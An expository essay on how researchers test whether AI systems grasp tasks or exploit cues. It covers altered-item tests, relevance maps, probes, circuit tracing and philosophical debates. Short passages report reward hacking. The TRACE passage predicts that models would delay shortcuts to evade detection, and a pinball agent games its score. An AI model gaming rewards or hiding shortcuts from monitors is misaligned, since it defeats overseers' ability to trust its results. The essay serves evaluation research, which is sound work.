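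The researchers still needed an altered-item test to label which responses really used the planted answer. They replaced that answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. Measured against these labels, TRACE had an F1 score near 1 for one of the mathematics models. A much larger language model that read the same reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off near 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

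TRACE can also help identify an unknown cue. Wang and colleagues split a model's responses into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and had a language model compare them, and the comparison revealed the identification numbers.

But a model can answer correctly from the start without taking a shortcut, either because it can solve the problem without written working or because it tends to write more than it needs. The method therefore suits problems that require long working. Wang and colleagues warn that it is less suitable for multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess from the options. The method also needs a baseline, for which they used the model's average score before training. That baseline would be too high if the model already took shortcuts then. They expect that if developers used the score as a training signal, models would learn to delay the shortcut until the end of their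 reasoning.

### Harder items, leaked items and untested changes

Models may do worse on altered items because the items are harder or stranger, not because a cue is missing. Testing people on the same items only partly checks for this, since items that are easy for people may still be unusual for a model. A picture of a rabbit with four ears, for example, is odd and also makes the usual number wrong. A useful control would be an equally odd picture in which the usual number is right, such as a green rabbit with two ears. If models counted those ears correctly, oddness alone would not explain their failures.

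The same problem affects comparisons between old and new test items. In *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026) had four models write software tests for two database programs, LevelDB and SAP HANA. LevelDB is public and was almost certainly in the models' training data, while SAP HANA is private. The researchers scored the tests by the share of small deliberate faults they caught. Given only the source code, all four models scored 100 per cent on LevelDB, where the human-written tests scored 53 per cent. On SAP HANA, the best score was 10 per cent, or 25 per cent when the model also received related files.

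Bekmyradov and colleagues attribute this gap largely to memory, and one of the generated tests was a near copy of an original. But as they acknowledge, the SAP HANA component is also more complex and over three times as long. The improvement with extra files suggests that some failures came from missing information. The perfect scores are puzzling too, because one model's tests ran only 63 per cent of LevelDB's lines. A test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs, so the deliberate faults cannot have been spread over the whole program.

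A public altered-item test can leak into training data like any other benchmark. McCoy and colleagues showed the effect by adding 30,000 items like those in HANS to the training data, after which most of the models that had failed the test did very well on it. If a later developer reported only the new score, readers could not tell whether the model had stopped relying on word overlap or had learnt the templates.

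New test items avoid this, and researchers can now generate them in large numbers. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that produces new puzzles on the same 16 ideas as ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023. Eight reasoning models averaged 54 per cent on the old puzzles and 31 per cent on the new ones. Leaked answers may explain some of the difference, but some of the new puzzles also seem harder. For example, the new counting puzzles require the model to draw its count as stripes over the original grid, while the old ones mostly used separate bars.

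The new puzzles also have ten test grids each, while the old ones have three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten for 93 per cent of puzzles but all ten for only 23 per cent, so one correct grid is weak evidence that a model has found a general rule. Solving all ten is a strict standard, because a model that had the right rule and applied it correctly 95 per cent of the time would meet it for only 60 per cent of puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B solved 63 per cent of all grids, and if those successes had been scattered at random, it would have completed only about 1 per cent of puzzles. It apparently had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one, or none, for others.

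A system that passes can handle the changes the evaluator made, but it may still fail when something else changes. McCoy and colleagues left some kinds of sentence out of the extra training and then tested BERT on them. It did well on some, such as sentences beginning with "certainly" or "probably". But it got none right on sentences like "The lawyer was advised by the actor", where it follows that the actor advised the lawyer. The extra training had weakened one cue, but it included many passive sentences whose hypothesis was false and none whose hypothesis was true. BERT had probably learnt a new cue from them, treating a passive premise as a sign that the hypothesis was false.

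## Looking inside the system

Examining a system's inner workings can reveal cues that nobody thought to vary in an altered-item test, because the evaluator starts from what the system computed rather than from a list of suspected cues. The evaluator needs access to the system's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input, so people outside a company can usually do this only with models whose parameters are public.

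Relevance maps show which parts of an input contributed to an answer. Researchers also use probes to look for particular information in the activations, and circuit tracing to try to follow the steps from question to answer. Any of these methods can mislead, so researchers check their findings by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Relevance maps

A relevance map starts from one input, such as a photograph, and the score that a classifier gave to one label, such as "horse". *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) shares that score out among the pixels. It works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and gives each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed. If z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, and R_j is the share that unit j has already received, then unit i receives

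R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

The fraction is unit i's share of the total input to unit j. The outer sum adds up what unit i gets back from all the units it fed.

Suppose a tiny network gives "horse" a score of 10, of which 8 came from unit A and 2 from unit B. Pixel 1 contributed 3 to A and pixel 2 contributed 1, so pixel 1 gets three quarters of A's 8, which is 6, and pixel 2 gets the other 2. Pixels 2 and 3 contributed equally to B, so each gets 1 of B's 2. The pixels end up with 6, 3 and 1, which add up to the original 10. Software then colours each pixel by its share to make a heatmap.

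Contributions can also be negative, which makes the shares harder to interpret. If one pixel contributes 5 to a unit and another contributes −4, the rule gives them 5 times and −4 times the unit's share. Practical versions of LRP adjust the rule to limit the size of these multiples.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare two classifiers that both did very well on a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older type that summarises the statistics of many small patches. For some horse pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, but the tags had gone unnoticed among the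 thousands of photographs.

The researchers confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell markedly, while the neural network's score hardly changed. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have used something else for those, though later accounts of this case tend to say simply that it recognised horses by the tag. To find out what it used, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, the tool that Delzer and Bender later tried. SpRAy computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and groups similar ones. To estimate the number of groups, it links similar maps into a network and computes a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from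 the links. If the maps fall into four well-separated groups, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. A person then looks at examples from each group.

SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two it relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

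The maps of single pictures had already revealed the tag, so here clustering only showed how it fitted in with the classifier's other methods. With the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses, SpRAy revealed a new problem. The network needed square pictures, so the software filled in the edges of the rest, and around aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The network had learnt to treat this filling as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Once they knew, they changed how the software filled in the edges, and this strongly affected the network's output.

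A map can look sensible even when the classifier relies on a cue, because it shows which pixels influenced the classifier but not what the classifier got from them. For example, a chest drain lies across the chest, so if a network detects a collapsed lung by the drain, its map could highlight much the same area a doctor would examine. To find out whether the network relies on the drain or the disease, someone would have to test it on pictures with the drain edited out or on patients without one. Clustering does not solve this problem, and it can group pictures by something irrelevant, as when it sorted the blond faces in Delzer and Bender's study by background colour.

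Sometimes a map is most useful for prompting a closer look at behaviour. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a video pinball game better than people did, and the maps showed that the flippers had no influence on its moves. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the network nudged the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a scoring switch. A real pinball machine would end the turn after a few shoves like this. The method is a good way to maximise the score in that program, but it is a shortcut if the task is to play pinball.

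Models trained without labels don't produce a score for "horse" that the analysis can divide up, so it can start from another output, such as how similar the model rates two pictures. In 2025, researchers reported that Clever Hans effects are widespread in these models too, and that a main source is the built-in biases of the learning methods. Developers often build many applications on one such model, so a cue the model relies on may affect all of them.

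### Probes and the Othello experiments

Relevance maps trace an answer back to the input, but a system may also work out something that isn't explicit in the input. In the board game Othello, for example, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move has to trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on which squares are black and which are white, which a list of moves doesn't directly show.

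In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the sequence of squares played, without the rules or any picture of the board, and learnt to predict the next move. Before training, 93 per cent of its top predictions were illegal; afterwards, 0.01 per cent were. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular first move out of the four possible.

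To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a system's activations, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. A *linear* probe can only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, while a more flexible probe has an extra layer. The table gives the lowest percentage error rate that each type of probe achieved at any layer of the network.

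| Network | Linear probe | Flexible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The untrained network is a necessary comparison because even its activations contain traces of the moves, and a flexible probe might reconstruct the board from those traces alone. On the untrained network, the flexible probe did little better than the linear one, so the low error rate in the last row must be due mostly to what the network had learnt.

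This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hans's eyes formed an image of the numeral on each card, and a good enough instrument could have read the numeral from that image, but the numeral had no effect on his tapping. A thought experiment in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to find out. An Othello player hears calls that nearly always name legal next moves, then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. If the player swapped one seed for the other kind and the calls changed accordingly, that would show that the calls depend on the seeds.

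Li and colleagues did the equivalent with activations. They chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different state for that square. Each step had the form

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

where x is the set of activations, L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers, because later layers also drew on unaltered activations from earlier moves and tended to restore the original colour.

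The researchers did this for 1,000 ordinary positions. Compared with the legal moves on the altered boards, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors. After the adjustment, the average was 0.12. Each misplaced move counts as two errors, one for the illegal move predicted and one for the legal move missed, so this amounts to six misplaced moves per 100 boards. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could never arise in a legal game, so the network could not have remembered what usually follows it. In those cases, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

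This is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on the position of the discs, which determines whether a move is legal, but it covers only one small network and one narrow task. Training on random games does not reward a network for learning which moves are good, and the experiment does not show whether the network trained that way learned this anyway.

The linear probes did badly because the researchers had trained them on the wrong categories. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The players alternate, so the same black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, and no fixed set of weights for "black" fits both. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" could recover the state of the board. An evaluator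 could also miss a cue by probing for the wrong categories, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a system lacks the information.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the investigation with seven families of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that models trained on Othello moves learn the layout of the board. But Othello is unusually easy to study, because researchers know the board has 64 squares and can compute what is on each one, so they know what to train a probe to find. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a model might infer from a patient's history.

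### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find the steps of a computation without deciding in advance what they are. Anthropic published two companion papers on it in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

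A model's individual units are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, made of 30 million *features*, with about 235 active on average at any token. Training rewarded the replacement for reproducing the original's internal outputs and penalised it for using many features at once. A person then looked at the texts in which a feature was active and gave the feature a name, such as "Texas".

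To trace an answer, the software takes one prompt and one output token. It calculates how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the strength of the connection, then discards the features and connections that matter least. Those that remain form an *attribution graph*. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing features in the original.

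In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph had links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it used the intermediate step. But the graph also had direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the answer came partly from a two-step inference and partly from an association between the two cities. A test designed only to classify the answer as reasoning or a shortcut would have missed this combination.

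The model added 36 and 59 using separate routes at the same time. One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and 59 led to a feature for a sum near 92. Another route handled only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these routes gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Changing the features mostly had the effects the graph predicted. Suppressing the features for either last digit disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate of size mostly intact, while suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers therefore warn against reading too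 much into the exact numbers.

When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found the same routes in this conversation as in the bare sum. They suggest that the model learnt to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training text, and learnt to add by a separate process. The graph covers only part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step elsewhere, but nothing in the results suggests one.

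### A shortcut or an unfamiliar method?

The model's method uses the last digits and approximate sizes of the two numbers, which are not cues because they help determine the sum. Schools don't teach this method, but that alone doesn't make it a shortcut. Part of it is also familiar, since many people know the sums of one-digit numbers by heart.

The method is also mathematically sound when the estimate is close enough. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is always closest to the right one. The model's estimate of 92 was 3 too low. An estimate of 89 would have been 6 too low, and the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. If the two routes combine roughly in this way, a bad estimate should produce an answer that is wrong by exactly ten. An evaluator could look for this pattern in the model's mistakes without access to its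 activations.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that have little to do with school arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict the minute at which an observation ended. In another text, it helped predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Merely storing "36 + 59 = 95" as a string would not explain why the model used the same feature here.

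Ameisen and colleagues describe the process as several rules of thumb working together, not one coherent procedure. This could count against it if the rules fail on sums that column addition handles, such as those with long numbers. To add two six-digit numbers this way, the model would still need an estimate within 5 of the answer, although the answer might be over a million. For two-digit sums, though, the method gives the right result and, unlike Hans's, depends on the right features.

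Medical questions are harder to judge, because there is no simple calculation to compare the graph with. Lindsey and colleagues told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits another diagnosis in the graph, a gallbladder problem.

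In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and slightly swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the model's features for a blocked artery received only weak input from the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed the two diagnoses or had some other basis for the question, a doubt that the answer alone would not have raised.

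### What a traced circuit leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are from those successes. Even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The software adds an error term at each point to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret those terms.

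The graphs also take the model's *attention* as given. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, for example from a hint in the question to the answer. A graph can show that information from the hint reached the answer, but not why the model drew on the hint, which is often the main question in a study of cues.

A graph that reveals no cue is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Suppose there is an even chance that a model relied on a cue, and that tracing would reveal such a cue a quarter of the time. If the graph shows nothing, the chance falls only from 50 to about 43 per cent. The quarter comes from the researchers' overall success rate, not a measured rate for finding cues, but they draw a similar conclusion about safety checks, saying that finding no problem should change one's opinion very little.

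The method also takes a lot of work. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, and testing that picture takes longer. Each graph explains one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so tracing all of them for one question could take a person a year. Researchers can instead trace a few tokens that seem decisive, but they have to guess which ones are.

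Claude 3.5 Haiku is old, and outsiders cannot inspect its activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public parameters. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others. Outsiders can therefore check the method independently, though not what the most capable commercial models do.

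### Turning activations into English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed *natural language autoencoders*, a newer method that describes activations in ordinary English and has been applied to a large model from 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain how the method works and argue that people expect too much of it.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a description of four or five short fragments. The second reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

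FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the descriptions were no more useful than guessing the average activations every time. According to Šekrst and Geld, the scores for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a set of activations and still be wrong about what they do. Suppose a description says that the activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first part to reconstruct the activations. If the second part were replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would then change only as much as the new wording altered the reconstruction.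 Changing the activations could expose the false claim, because the two claims predict different effects on the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's own tests partly support this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from the descriptions, true claims mattered more for the reconstruction than false ones. But false claims on a related subject mattered more than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if descriptions score higher for being close to the subject. The test covered only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with it. They also found that the rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

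The argument shows that the reconstruction score does not establish that an explanation is correct. The explanations may still usually be right, and some have led to real discoveries. For example, explanations of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt pointed that way. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses, and they could then rely on the data instead of the explanations.

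In another case, descriptions of the model's activations at the end of a line of verse suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The researchers used the description to decide what to try, and the evidence comes from the intervention.

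Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where people most want to use the method. In some descriptions, a model believes it is being tested, and the measured level of this "belief" rises and falls as expected when researchers make the prompts less or more realistic. But activations that only tracked artificial wording or the typical format of a benchmark would rise and fall in the same way. So the description might attribute a belief to a model that has only detected a cue.

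Their objection is weaker when an evaluator wants to know whether an answer depends on a particular cue. The evaluator can then treat the description as a hypothesis, like a model's own explanation, and test it by changing the cue and seeing whether the answer changes.

The method is much less useful for ruling cues out. In each of the Claude models, it reads only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in that layer is lost in the translation into English. A cue could affect the answer through the lost part, or through another layer, without appearing in any description.

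## What would count as grasping the task

An evaluator can learn a good deal about what a system's answers depend on by altering test items and examining activations. Philosophers disagree about whether that could ever show that the system understands anything. The working definition of grasp concerns only what an answer depends on. Some philosophers think this leaves out the most important part of understanding, while others think understanding involves little more.

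### Whether behaviour can ever be enough

The best-known argument that behaviour is never enough to show understanding is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room where people outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters in an English rulebook and passes back the characters it prescribes. If the rulebook is good enough, the people outside will think a native speaker wrote the answers, though Searle doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer also just follows rules about symbols, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

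The most common objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what any character meant. Defenders say that the memorised program could be a second system in the same head, and that the man's ignorance is no better evidence about it than a single brain cell's ignorance is about him. Better test results can't resolve this dispute, because both sides already assume the room's answers are perfect.

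A dog could play poker in the same way, by matching his cards to diagrams in a rulebook and following its instructions for betting. Searle would say that this dog doesn't understand poker either, but the argument is weaker for poker than for Chinese. The Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to something outside the room, and the man has never connected the two. A flush is just five cards of one suit, and its value comes only from the rules. A dog who always recognises a flush and bets accordingly is missing less than the man, though the dog may not know that the chips stand for money.

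Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and outputs the next line. It would pass any test of that length, but Block argued that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'. If he is right, two systems can behave identically but differ in intelligence because of how they produce the behaviour.

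Critics object that nobody could build such a store. If a questioner types 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each, the machine needs replies for 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that his argument was about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be logically possible. That seems a fair reply, but the objection still matters to an evaluator, because any real system that does well on a long and varied test must be using something more compact than a list of whole conversations.

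For a narrower task, though, the store may be small. There are 2,598,960 possible five-card poker hands, and a table of their ranks would fit easily on a phone. A dog who had memorised this table would rank every hand correctly without a signaller. By the working definition he would grasp the ranking of five-card hands, since his answer depends only on the cards and is always right. Anyone who finds this absurd agrees with Block that the method matters. The method also matters in practice, because if the players make twos wild, the table is wrong for most hands that contain a two, and the dog can't work out the new ranks from the old ones.

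### Performance as the standard

Alan Turing's position was more cautious than the opposite view he is often cited for, that a machine which performs well enough thereby thinks. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Turing considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing asked instead whether a computer could do well in a game where a judge tries to tell it from a person by exchanging written messages. Rapaport reads this as a description of when people will judge something to be intelligent, not as a test of whether it is.

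Turing noted that oral examiners already use a version of the imitation game, without the human competitor, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An examiner can follow up any answer with a question the candidate could not have prepared for.

How much we learn from such a test depends on the examiner. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Someone who accepts the AI-written summary above a list of search results has in effect given the system a pass after a friendly conversation. Most of Hans's visitors did the same, while Pfungst probed. A dog who relies on signals would get through any number of friendly games but fail as soon as an opponent asked the signaller to leave. We can therefore judge by performance without having to be impressed by the dog.

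Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skilled behaviour that nobody involved understands. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite understands the design. He thought comprehension was made up of competences and came in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that people have and termites lack. On this view, a dog who can rank hands, estimate his chances and recognise a bluff does not need a further ingredient to understand poker.

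This avoids Searle's problem of how understanding could get into the room, but it leaves open which competences count and how many a system needs. The dog with the memorised table has one competence, which is perfect within its range. Most people would want to see how he played with wild cards before saying he understood poker, which suggests they care about how far a competence extends as well as how reliable it is.

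### Degrees of understanding and internal organisation

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that whether AI understands is not a yes-or-no question, and proposes several tiers of understanding that depend on how a system is organised inside. Roughly, a system on the lowest tier connects different appearances of the same thing. On the next tier it keeps track of the current state of things, and on the highest it uses a principle that links many facts, so it doesn't have to store each one separately.

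A dog on the lowest tier would recognise a flush in any suit. A dog on the middle tier would also remember which cards he had seen, and one on the highest tier could work out his chances in a new situation. If he holds four hearts and exchanges his fifth card, which is not a heart, nine of the 47 cards he can't see are hearts, so he has a 19 per cent chance of completing the flush. If three other hearts are face up, six of the 44 unseen cards are hearts and the chance drops to 14 per cent. A dog who had only learnt to bet modestly on four hearts would bet the same amount both times.

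The paper argues that research on the inner workings of language models makes it increasingly hard to maintain that they only imitate patterns in text. It also stresses that models, unlike people, run several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses two routes to add 36 and 59. A poker-playing dog might likewise have a sound method for flushes and rely on the signaller for everything else. To describe him, one would have to assess each skill separately rather than give a single verdict on whether he understands poker.

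This approach requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. It also doesn't refute Searle, who could accept everything researchers find in the activations and still call it symbol manipulation.

### Is pattern matching the opposite of understanding?

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, in people as well as machines. They are responding to the common objection that language models only match patterns and so don't understand anything. Their evidence is how models handle text in which random nonsense has replaced most of the meaningful words. Given enough of the surrounding nonsense text, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

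One of their texts was a sports report published on the day of the test, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have seen it in training. The nonsense version kept the numbers, the word endings and small words such as "in" and "which". From "88 plonges for 884 spelchs", the model worked out that a player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards. It also recovered the offer of a one-year deal for 12 million dollars. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro received a passage on American law with every content word replaced by "BLANK", and recovered the rule that federal law overrides state law.

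Where the remaining words did not settle the meaning, the model filled in something common. It had been told to produce a full translation, so it had to write something. In the sports report, it named the wrong teams and turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". In the legal passage, it turned labels on hearing aids into warnings on cigarette packets. A reader who saw only the fluent result couldn't tell which parts came from the text and which came from what such texts usually contain.

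Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas have so far published selected examples and a rough measure of similarity for 150 passages, and promise a full account later. Even so, the examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that models just repeat stored text. The researchers also point out that people's reasoning is less rule-like than it seems. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet people often mistook numbers like 798 for odd ones.

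Saying that a system is "only matching patterns" tells us very little about whether it grasps the task, because the patterns may be relevant or irrelevant. A dog that responds to five cards of one suit is playing poker, at least in part, while a dog that responds to a cough from someone who can see the cards isn't, even though both are matching patterns.

### Failing a test despite having the ability

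Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a system lacks an ability because it failed a test. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes an example from animal research, in which early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and studies with other methods suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

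Psychologists distinguish between *competence*, what a system can do, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines often ignore this distinction. He suggested giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or designing a version of the task to suit each.

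Voudouris and colleagues give arithmetic as an example. Language models have often failed at sums with long numbers, but these failures don't necessarily mean that they can't add. A model receives numbers as tokens, which may each contain several digits, and the groups of digits in one number may not line up with those in the other. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

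The distinction is also easy to abuse, because almost any failure can be blamed on bad conditions. Von Osten blamed Hans's moods, but Pfungst had ruled out that explanation by mixing trials with informed and uninformed questioners. Anyone who claims that a system has an ability it failed to show should identify the obstacle, remove it, and check whether the system succeeds. If a dog keeps losing at poker because his paws are too clumsy to handle the chips, he should start winning when someone else handles the chips for him.

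### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which set off a long argument about failures of this kind. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

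The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder versions of a puzzle.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he says was written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 82,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. In one replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to keep its answer from getting too long. Lawsen found a worse problem in the river-crossing puzzle, where actors and their agents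 must cross in a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study included such puzzles and marked the models as failing them.

In a revised version, the Apple team removed the impossible puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They had a good answer to the rest of the argument about length. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255, long before they could have run out of room. A model that was only keeping its answer short would have stopped rather than made an illegal move. Lawsen himself acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit.

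Small slips may also add up over a long list of moves. If a model solves 95 per cent of five-disk puzzles and is equally likely to slip on any move of any puzzle, it would solve an eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about two thirds of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple tested, was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to collapse at seven or eight. Slips at a constant rate don't seem to explain the whole decline. The models must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles, even though the rule for choosing the next move stays the same.

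Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested more directly whether answer length explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position at the start of each request. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Having two copies of the model take turns made the results worse, and in most runs they went back and forth between legal positions without making progress. So the length of a single answer was not the main obstacle, at least for this model.

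Their results for the river crossing supported the critics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs and a boat for two, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved that version easily. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take 197 crossings but hardly any planning, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

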